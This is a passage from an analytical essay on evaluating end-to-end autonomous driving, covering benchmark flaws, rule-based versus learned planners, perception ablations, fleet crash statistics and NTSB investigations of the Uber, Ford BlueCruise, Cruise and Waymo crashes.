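*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* defends open-loop testing, arguing that its problems come from the choice of test scenes and measures, and that it is fast enough to speed up development. Results from Bench2Drive partly support this. Bench2Drive's recorded clips contain more varied behaviour than nuScenes, and on them the blind network's path error was 3.64 metres, against 0.73 for UniAD, so an open-loop test with harder scenes did expose the blind network's weakness.

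Path error is still not a reliable guide in harder scenes. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, trained several versions of one system and tested them on Bench2Drive. A version trained by ordinary imitation had a path error of 0.87 metres and an average success rate of 14.9% in merging and overtaking. Another version, which never learned directly from the recorded driver's path, had a larger path error of 2.89 metres but a success rate of 33.4%.

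### Closed-loop scores have faults too

Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's software sometimes overrides the tested system's steering. The controller that turns the system's path into a steering angle also calculates the angle towards the next point on the route, and uses this route angle instead whenever it is smaller or the two differ too much. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames. The override can hide a system's failure to correct its drift, and it can cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

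The researchers switched the substitution off and ran two systems on a ten-route subset that many teams use for quick tests. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and its success rate from 30% to zero. VAD's score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. The researchers also tested a program that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the next route point. It scored 48.57, within five points of what both systems scored under the normal rules.

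A second fault was the spacing of the route points. In the training data, the next point was usually about 5 metres ahead of the car, but in the test it was often tens of metres away and moved in jumps. Matching the training distances raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32. Bench2Drive's comfort score was also flawed, because it divides each run into one-second pieces and a stationary car passes every piece. Across eight systems, comfort correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still.

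Ten routes are too few to rank systems precisely, and stronger systems score well above the sensorless program. But many papers use UniAD and VAD as baselines, and some of the improvement they report may come from the test software.

HUGSIM avoids CARLA's artificial graphics but has other limits. According to Look, it inserts only cars and doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane. Although the car does drive, HUGSIM's score is based mostly on the planned path. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts the open-source driver assistance system openpilot and compares it with one planner from each main family of end-to-end design. A fair comparison required resampling the simulator's cameras to match the layout and frame timing each planner had trained with.

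### When hand-written planners beat learned ones

In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues showed that a planner with almost no learning could beat the learned planners of the time on nuPlan. Their program, PDM-Closed, generates several candidate paths along the lane at different speeds, simulates each briefly, and picks the best using a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own score. The result suggested that rules could match most of what learned planners had achieved, at least in ordinary traffic with perfect perception.

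Look's results table shows how far that has changed. The first score in each cell is for traffic that replays its recorded movements, and the second is for traffic that reacts.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 / 92.1 | 65.1 / 75.2 |
| Look's best on nuPlan | Rules | 90.0 / 90.4 | 75.3 / 79.3 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 / 90.6 | not reported |
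| Diffusion Planner | Imitation learning | 89.9 / 82.8 | 76.0 / 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Imitation plus rules | 94.3 / 92.9 | 78.9 / 82.0 |

Learned planners combined with rules now lead. Without the rules, Diffusion Planner scores 11 points higher than PDM-Closed in hard scenarios with replayed traffic, but 6 points lower when the other cars react. The hard set favors PDM-Closed's rivals because the set's designers chose scenarios that PDM-Closed handles badly. Even Look's planner, which uses textbook methods, beats PDM-Closed on this set.

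The best-performing planner has changed more than once in 2026. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that RAD, a newer planner that replans more flexibly, significantly outperformed both PDM-Closed and recent hybrids. *Mosaic* (2026) treats Gigaflow, the self-play program, as the best learned planner on nuPlan. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves hybrids out of its main comparison because their scores reflect both the learned planner and the rules that correct it. That makes sense for studying learning, but a carmaker would care about the combined score.

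Planners that use rules still do better on unfamiliar roads. *Dash2Sim* (2026) reports tests in simulated roadworks reconstructed from dashcam videos, again with perfect perception. The rule-based PDM-Closed outscored every purely learned planner by 20 to 35 points in replayed traffic, though it drove very conservatively, and a hybrid called Pluto did best. Roadworks are rare in training recordings, which probably explains why planners that copy recorded driving handle them badly, while a rule to keep clear of obstacles still applies there.

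### The same perception with a different planner

In all the nuPlan results, the rule-based planners had perfect information. Look tested whether such planners would still work with the imperfect output of an end-to-end system. It kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced only its planner, using 16 textbook planners in turn. Each combined a method for finding a path with a method for choosing the speed along it. They used the objects and road areas that UniAD detected and the forecasts it made, and had no detailed map.

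On HUGSIM's 436 scenarios, nine of the 16 other planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best, a textbook planner, raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. It searches for a path around stationary objects that the car can physically follow, then adjusts steering and speed over the next three seconds to avoid the forecast positions of moving objects. In 80 scenarios built around a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the textbook planner hit it in 13.

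UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner finished the route using the same perception, so UniAD's planner was at fault. In 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment can't show whether the cause was bad perception or two bad planners. Look did not run the planners with the simulator's true positions, which would have helped to settle this. So at least 17% of the crashes came from UniAD's planning, and the number that came from its perception is unknown.

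The textbook planner had no advantage against cars that swerved towards it, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts alone for warning, and they did not predict the swerve. It also left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's road map often missed the branch that the car needed.

Two other findings suggest that UniAD's planner leaves much of its perception output unused. Look cites earlier work in which a simple rule, braking for whatever UniAD detected ahead, outscored UniAD's planner in simulated emergencies. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that the planner made little use of UniAD's perception features, although perception and prediction worked well.

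*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026), a later paper by the same team, replaced the planning parts of UniAD and VAD. The new part copies the recorded path but not the recorded speed. Instead, it scores possible speeds on whether each would cause a collision or make it impossible to stop for a red light or stop sign. If no speed is safe enough, the car brakes. The change raised UniAD's driving score on Bench2Drive by 28.5 points and VAD's by 32.7. Some of the gain may come from the new part's use of separate controllers for steering and speed.

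UniAD dates from 2022, so these results may not hold for newer end-to-end systems. On the same HUGSIM scenarios, WA-JEPA, a learned system from 2026, scored 44.9, three points above the best textbook planner. It did better than that planner in the easy and medium scenarios but worse in the hard ones.

### Removing perception from an end-to-end system

If end-to-end planners make little use of perception, removing parts of it should do little harm. Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025), in *MAP*, tested this with UniV2X, a system similar to UniAD that also receives data from roadside sensors. They blanked out the output of one module at a time before it reached the planner and compared the planned paths with recordings. The average path error was 3.46 metres with everything working, 3.43 without tracking, 3.46 without the map and 3.43 without motion prediction.

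The pattern was different for collisions. Removing either tracking or motion prediction raised the average collision rate from 0.34% to 0.74%, while removing the map raised it only to 0.44%. A system that ignores other vehicles will still follow the road, so its path stays close to the recorded one until another vehicle gets in the way.

Even the collision result is weak evidence, because there were so few collisions. The reported rates change in steps of about 0.15 percentage points, which implies roughly 675 test cases. Without tracking, the collision rate at 4.5 seconds ahead rose from 0.59% to 1.04%, which would be a rise from four collisions to seven. Yin and colleagues' own design drops tracking and motion prediction and makes better use of the map. Its path error fell to 2.48 metres, but its collision rate was 0.94%, which they suspect is due to the missing modules.

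Blanking out a module after training is a different experiment from never training it, because perception labels may already have taught the shared layers to recognise pedestrians, even if the planner no longer receives the list of them. Su and colleagues tested the second case by training DriveMamba, their end-to-end system, without perception labels. Its path error was 0.46 metres, compared with 0.44 for the full version, and its collision rate was 0.20%, compared with 0.15%. They conclude that a planning-only system can perform quite well. But they ran this comparison open-loop on nuScenes, where a network with no camera input also performs well.

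### Improving perception instead

Su and colleagues also enlarged two parts of DriveMamba. A bigger image network improved object detection, while a deeper decoder, which relates objects, lanes and the car's path to each other, improved driving.

| Version of DriveMamba | Detection score (NDS) on nuScenes | Driving score in CARLA | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, 3 decoder layers | 45.4 | 51.1 | 1 of 10 |
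| Large image network, 3 decoder layers | 59.9 | 55.8 | 2 of 10 |
| Small image network, 12 decoder layers | 45.4 | 66.5 | 4 of 10 |

The deeper decoder even made some perception slightly worse, with average precision for objects falling from 34.8 to 33.1. Su and colleagues suggest that the system was learning the perception that planning needs at the expense of the rest. Consistent with this, a deeper decoder improved detection of objects and lanes within 5 metres of the car's future path. The driving tests used the same ten routes on which Aghajanzadeh and colleagues' sensorless program scored 48.57, and the smallest version of the system scored only slightly higher.

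Driving improved more clearly when researchers changed what the perception component learned. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, used existing large vision models trained on many images. During training, their method compares the driving system's internal features with the vision model's features for the same image, and trains the driving system to relate parts of the scene in a similar way. Engineers discard the vision model after training, so the system in the car is no larger or slower than before.

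On NAVSIM's main test set, this raised TransFuser from 83.6 to 89.0 and two other planners by 7.4 and 10.9 points. When the researchers repeated the training with a vision model whose parameters were random, to check that the content of the features mattered, TransFuser lost 1.6 points. The planners also improved on HUGSIM without further training, but by less, between 2.7 and 6.4 points.

A repeat of the experiment tested five vision models, with and without auxiliary perception supervision, which trains TransFuser to also output objects and an overhead map. With this supervision, TransFuser scored between 88.8 and 89.3 whichever model it copied. Without it, scores ranged from 86.4 to 89.1. Perception labels therefore protected against a poor choice of vision model. They added almost nothing with a good one, and only one point without any vision model (83.6 against 82.6).

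A more accurate overhead map did not always improve driving. With perception labels, the vision model that most improved TransFuser's map produced the lowest of the five driving scores, though all five were within half a point of each other. The study's best planner used no perception labels and scored 92.3, compared with 97.9 for recorded human driving.

Huang and colleagues used perception to guide training. Their system detects lane centre lines, and during training the nearest centre line replaces the recorded human path wherever the two are close. It also penalises planned paths that overlap the predicted positions of other vehicles. These changes raised the driving score on Bench2Drive from 42.35 for VAD, a similar design, to 78.08, and the success rate from 15% to 48.6%. Huang and colleagues warn that the method depends on accurate perception. The simulator supplied perfect training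 labels for the lanes, which would be expensive to produce for real streets.

### What these scores can show about rare hazards

In Zhang and colleagues' study, TransFuser's overhead map almost never marked pedestrians correctly. On a scale of 0 to 100, the overlap between predicted and true pedestrian areas was 0.0 for the original system and at most 0.2 after the improvements. Pedestrians are small and hard to place on an overhead map, and the system's features may contain information about them that the map leaves out. Still, a system can score 89 out of 100 on a leading benchmark while its map misses practically every pedestrian.

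This is because the score is an average over many scenes. NAVSIM's main test set has 12,146, so one scene that drops from full marks to zero lowers the score by 0.008 points. The 0.5-point spread between vision models is equivalent to about 60 such scenes. A system that hits a pedestrian stepping out from between parked vans in each of ten scenes loses less than a tenth of a point.

The same caution applies to sensors. *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on NAVSIM's first version of 84.0 for TransFuser with cameras and lidar, and 83.8 for a camera-only version of the design. This is evidence that lidar adds little to that design in the test's mostly ordinary scenes, but we can infer very little from it about unlit roads at night, where lidar should matter most.

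Tests with perfect information set an upper limit on what better perception could add. On NAVSIM's hard set, PDM-Closed scored 56.6 when given the true positions of everything. The best camera-based planner in Zhang, Tian and colleagues' comparison scored 49.2, up from 32.8 before the visual training. Perception can't explain the whole gap between the two because they also plan differently. But PDM-Closed scored far below 100 even with perfect information, and much of the remaining difficulty on that test is in planning.

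### What the crash records show

Road records include the pedestrians, darkness and bad luck that benchmarks mostly leave out. Waymo has published the most detailed ones. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with estimates for human drivers on similar roads in those cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 95% confidence interval for the last figure is wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were very few of these crashes.

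Insurance claims support the same conclusion. In 2024, researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent car models. This second comparison helps separate the effect of the driving system from that of newer brakes and better crash protection.

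Waymo's staff wrote the first study and helped with the second, and the company benefits from the conclusion. But US regulators publish reports of its crashes, so outsiders can check the count. The estimate for human drivers is less certain because many minor crashes go unreported. Researchers have to adjust police records upwards, and the size of the adjustment affects the result. A different adjustment could narrow a gap of 80% or more, but no plausible one would remove it.

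Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. For years the company published the distance its cars travelled per crash with Autopilot on. In late 2025 the figure was more than 6 million miles, compared with about 700,000 for the average American car. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, but only about 18% of crashes in police records involve an airbag, as the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), noted when it closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024. Comparing Tesla's count with all police-recorded crashes would therefore make Autopilot look about five times safer than it is.

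Road type also affects crash rates, and people used Autopilot mostly on motorways, where all cars crash less often per mile. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's earlier figures for this in a 2023 analysis. Before any adjustment, cars using Autopilot appeared to crash 43% less often than Teslas with only basic safety features. Adjusting for road type reduced the difference to about 10%, and adjusting for drivers' ages as well removed it.

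Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The public files list individual crashes but not the miles each fleet drove, so they don't give a crash rate. Tesla reports many more crashes than most carmakers, partly because it has many cars and they automatically send it crash data, while other makers may never learn of a crash. During 2025, Tesla also had the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes removed from the public files as confidential business information, so readers couldn't tell whether the system had failed to detect something.

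### How many miles a comparison needs

Deaths are too rare to settle much. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without any is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that its rate is below the national average, that chance must be no more than 5% at r = 1.2 per 100 million, which gives

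n = 3/r = 250 million miles

without a single death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument in 2016, when the death rate was slightly lower, and arrived at 275 million miles. Waymo's entire fleet had driven about 200 million by the autumn of 2026.

Injury crashes are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. Waymo's studies put the human rate in its cities at about four per million miles. Over 56.7 million miles, that would be about 227 crashes. Waymo had around a fifth as many, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Tesla's taxis had driven about one million miles without supervision, according to the TechRadar comparison. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have a 9% chance of having at most one injury crash in that distance, so even a record that good could be luck.

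Choosing between two driving systems is much harder than comparing one of them with people, because the difference is likely to be smaller. Suppose one fleet has r₁ injury crashes per million miles and another has r₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, each fleet must drive about

m = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂)/(r₁ − r₂)² million miles.

If one fleet has one injury crash per million miles and the other has half as many, each must drive 47 million miles to detect the difference. If the second has only 20% fewer crashes, each must drive 353 million. To detect a 20% difference in deaths from the national rate, each fleet would need to drive about 29 billion miles. Companies also update their software often, so any one version drives only a small part of a fleet's total miles.

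### Why the records can't separate the designs

Even with enough miles of data, comparing Waymo and Tesla would reveal little about which architecture drives more reliably. Waymo's system isn't purely modular, and the two companies' cars differ in sensors and maps as well as software. If Waymo's cars miss fewer pedestrians at night, the reason could just as easily be lidar as the software's design.

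The two companies' cars have also driven in different places. Waymo's 56.7 million miles were in cities the company had already mapped and tested, and the study compared them with human driving on ordinary streets, excluding motorways. Tesla sells driver assistance to owners who may switch it on almost anywhere. A system used in fewer places will usually look safer, even if it would do worse than its rival on the rival's roads.

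A supervised Tesla's crash rate measures the car and its driver together. An attentive driver prevents crashes that the software would have caused, which makes the software look better, while a driver who trusts it too much may make it look worse. Owners also choose when to use the software, and may switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction. Waymo's cars have no driver to intervene, and the company decides when conditions are too bad to operate.

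A cleaner test would put both kinds of software in identical cars, with the same sensors and maps, and assign them at random to the same streets. A company with a large fleet could run such a trial, and Tesla came close when it moved to a single network in 2024. But Tesla released the new version alongside other changes and did not publish matched crash rates for the two versions. The public evidence comparing the two designs therefore comes mainly from simulators.

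## Which crashes began with an object missed or misclassified?

A car's logs sometimes show why it crashed, which crash rates can't do. In the best-documented crashes, the sensors usually detected something in the road, but the car kept going because the software misclassified the object, predicted the wrong path for it or assigned it too low a confidence. Engineers had also written rules for handling uncertain detections, and most of the cars had a person at the wheel who was supposed to catch the mistake.

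### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat at the wheel to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. This table is based on the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

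| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
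| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar detected Herzberg first, and lidar supplied all the later classifications. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. This perception error had such serious effects because of how the prediction stage used the classifications.

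Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. Without a measured velocity, the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software gave the object a goal typical of its class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. The software therefore switched between two wrong predictions, and until 1.5 seconds before impact neither put Herzberg in the car's way.

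Judging from the width of the road, she walked about 30 feet (9 metres) across it in those 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 metres per second. The software could have calculated this movement from two positions a second apart, however it classified her.

The system had a pedestrian class, but it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's observed movement if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian. Uber's staff knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. The company's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training course included practice with motorised pedestrian dummies.

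These faults were in hand-written rules for how one stage uses another's output. An end-to-end network that passes on learned features has no class label whose change could erase an object's history. It could still have failed here, because recorded driving rarely includes a person pushing a bicycle across a dark multi-lane road.

### The second without braking

1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second.

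The software then withheld braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay, which they called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was expected to take over, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car was designed to brake up to its limits if a crash was still avoidable, and otherwise only to sound an alarm and slow gently. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

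At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was doing 19.8 metres per second and was 107 metres from Herzberg. Its stopping distance is d = vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t is the delay before braking and a is its deceleration. At Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², the car needed 19.8²/(2 × 7) = 28 metres to stop once it began braking. It could therefore have waited (107 − 28)/19.8 = 4.0 seconds before braking and still have stopped in time.

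The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second 1.2 seconds before the crash and, based on its recorded speeds, was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 26.6 metres to stop. If the brakes had reached that deceleration instantly, the car would have hit her at √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) = 7.8 metres per second, or 17 mph.

They could not have done so under Uber's other limit, which made braking take 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. With that limit and no one-second delay, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph, only 4 mph lower than it was. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast, which together would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Tempe police measured the Volvo's maximum braking on that road at 0.92 g, which implies that immediate full braking 1.2 seconds before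 impact could only just have stopped the car in time.

Uber had set the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, the standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

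Uber also changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber's engineers had by then studied this crash for months, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

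The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

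That ranking follows from how Uber had divided the work between the car and its operator. Uber designed the car not to brake hard in the worst emergencies and relied on the operator to do so. It had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and it rarely checked the videos of its operators. The NTSB cited research showing that people get worse at monitoring automation the more rarely it fails, so Uber should have planned for operators' lapses.

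### BlueCruise and three stationary cars

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024, eight days apart, in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles on American motorways. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, a driver assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads but requires them to keep watching. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford doing 74.7 mph hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford doing 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a stopped Toyota Prius, killing the drivers of both stopped cars.

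Neither Ford braked or steered before impact. Adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking might have slowed the cars but did not, each for a different reason.

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Ford designed its version to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. The rule covered only vehicles that the sensors had never registered as moving, so it did not apply to a car that braked to a stop in view. Ford gave the usual reason, avoiding false alarms from signs and bridges, and added that braking for them at high speed would endanger the traffic behind.

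The difficulty grows with speed because the car has to decide from further away. At 75 mph, a car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 187 metres to stop. At that distance, a one-degree error in measuring an object's direction misplaces it sideways by 3.3 metres, nearly a full lane, so a post on the hard shoulder can appear to be in the car's path. Ford warned in its owner's manual that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but the manual did not mention the 65 mph rule.

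Automatic emergency braking has no such speed limit for vehicles, but it needs much stronger evidence before it acts because it brakes hard. Ford's system combined camera and radar data, gave each detected vehicle a confidence level from 0 to 5, and would brake only at level 5. A radar echo from a stationary object was unlikely to be enough without support from the camera.

The car in Philadelphia recorded what the combined system reported during the last two seconds before impact. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds, the system was tracking a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and about 5 metres to the right. This was probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved round the stopped cars. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds, the system listed no vehicle ahead. At 0.4 seconds, it listed a stationary vehicle 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0. It requested a driver warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

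A low-resolution picture from the car's camera, saved one second before impact, shows the stopped car about 100 feet (30 metres) ahead, but the camera software did not report it as a threat. By the time the combined system listed the Elantra, even immediate braking at 10 metres per second squared over the last 15 metres would only have slowed the car from 32.1 to 27 metres per second (60 mph) at impact.

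Lowering the confidence threshold from 5 to 1 would therefore not have prevented this crash, because the Elantra was missing from the record for most of the last two seconds and had a confidence of 0 when it appeared. The cause is still somewhat uncertain. The record lists only the vehicle that the software had selected as the one ahead, so it can't show whether the radar had picked up an earlier echo that a filter discarded. It also begins too late, because two seconds before impact the Ford was 64 metres from the Elantra and would already have had to brake at 7.9 metres per second squared to stop.

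Even less is known about the San Antonio crash, because the part of the car that should have stored this information recorded nothing. Other records show that emergency braking was on but the car never requested it. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed with enough confidence to brake.

No widely used test at the time would have revealed the weakness. The US government's rating programme tested emergency braking against a stopped car at up to 25 mph, and the European programme went up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in both. The NTSB concluded that the two crashes were probably beyond what the Ford's systems could do. But a US standard that takes effect for most new cars in 2029 will require them to respond in such situations.

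### Why the board blamed the drivers

The NTSB still named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. A Level 2 driver remains responsible for driving, so the board asked whether an attentive driver could have reacted. In San Antonio, the road was lit and the Honda was in clear view for 1,300 feet (396 metres), about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver a few seconds ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time. The Ford's driver was looking at directions to a charging station on the central screen and looked at the road for at most about one of the last five seconds.

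In Philadelphia, the road gave drivers a view of at least 524 feet (160 metres). A car travelling at 71 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 72 metres to stop, which leaves the driver 2.8 seconds to notice and react. At the 45 mph limit, the driver would have had 6.5 seconds, and the cruise control rule about stationary vehicles would not have applied. The Genesis may have hidden the stopped cars for part of that time, but the board couldn't determine how long. It estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol level was nearly twice the legal limit or higher, and an image from inside the car shows her holding what appears to be a phone above the steering wheel.

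In the San Antonio crash, the NTSB listed the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda as a contributing cause. In the Philadelphia crash, it instead cited the driver's speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise operate so far above the speed limit.

These findings are fair under the rules of Level 2, but they are weaker evidence of whether the arrangement is sensible. Both drivers had relied on a system that handled nearly all of their driving, and neither could have learned from the manual that cruise control would ignore a stopped car at 70 mph. In both cars, the camera that watches the driver's eyes rated the driver as attentive during the last five seconds before the crash. When a perception failure is expected, as Ford expected this one, the driver has to be ready for it every time.

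In Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, Tesla cars using Autopilot drove into the sides of lorries crossing their path, and both drivers died. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise crossing traffic. In Culver City, California, in 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a parked fire engine after the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB cited drivers' inattention and overreliance on the automation in all three crashes. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on in Williston, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Another fatal Autopilot crash, in Mountain View, California, began with a lane-keeping error.

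### What it costs to brake for nothing

Ford chose to risk missing a stopped car because it feared the opposite mistake, braking when nothing is in the way. Tesla drivers have complained that their cars do this, slowing sharply and often at motorway speed. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into sudden braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years.

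NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the regulator and 25,731 reports from Tesla, some of which may describe the same events. Tesla's reports alone amount to one for every 27 cars. The summary lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA announced on 2 July 2026 that it had closed the case, and Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) attributes the decision to a low demonstrated hazard to drivers.

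Complaints had also become rare. NHTSA counted 300 when it opened the investigation, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 so far in 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). In early 2022, Tesla had released software updates to address the problem. NHTSA found that the braking did not move the cars sideways in their lanes or close the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a collision.

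Many thousands of unnecessary slowdowns led to no recorded injury, while the two Ford crashes into stopped cars killed three people. This suggests that slowing unnecessarily is usually far less harmful than hitting a stopped car. It also supports slowing gently when the system is unsure about an object, as some of the safeguards tested in simulation do.

Ford still had reasons not to let its cars brake as hard as possible for every doubtful echo. A full emergency stop at 75 mph in front of a lorry is much more dangerous than a brief slowdown, and owners would soon switch the feature off if their cars braked for every overpass. The Tesla drivers could also cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator. The falling number of complaints suggests that Tesla reduced its false alarms, but the updated software may also miss more real hazards. To check, NHTSA would need to count the stopped vehicles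 that the cars failed to brake for before and after the change.

### How a wrong collision type led to a dragging

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, throwing her in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, and stopped. It then drove forward with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

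Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. An attached technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent traces the dragging to an error that began just before the taxi hit the woman. The software's track of her had become inaccurate, so it placed her beside the taxi when she was in front of it. The collision detection system used this position and recorded a side impact.

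Cruise's software chose the taxi's response based on the type of collision. It was supposed to keep the car where it was after a frontal impact, and to pull over after a side impact of the kind the taxi had recorded, so as not to block traffic. Pulling over is a reasonable response to being scraped by another car, and San Francisco officials had been complaining for months about robotaxis that stopped in the street. In this crash, that response made the taxi drive on with a person trapped beneath it.

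Another perception failure kept the taxi from stopping sooner. The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the taxi's left side throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, so the planner had no pedestrian to avoid. The taxi finally stopped when its software detected irregular wheel speeds caused by her body. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would have checked before driving on.

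The errors came from perception, but Cruise's engineers had let perception's output trigger a dangerous manoeuvre. The software moved the taxi or kept it still according to the type of collision, which it determined from the same faulty track, and it did not separately check that the space under the car was clear. Keeping the car still after any contact with a person would have been safer, though the software would still have had to recognise that the contact was with a person. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars the following month and changed the software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one.

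### Waymo's towed pickup and utility pole

Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, followed two minor crashes in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle, partly in a traffic lane and partly in the central turning lane. A Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo told regulators that its software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup was persistently misaligned with the truck towing it. By this account the fault was in prediction. Waymo's explanation does not suggest that the cars failed to detect the pickup, a large solid object that is easy for lidar to detect. Vehicles nearly always travel in roughly the direction they point, and a prediction model trained on ordinary traffic will rely on that pattern. If the forecast is wrong, the planner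 may steer the car into space that it treats as empty.

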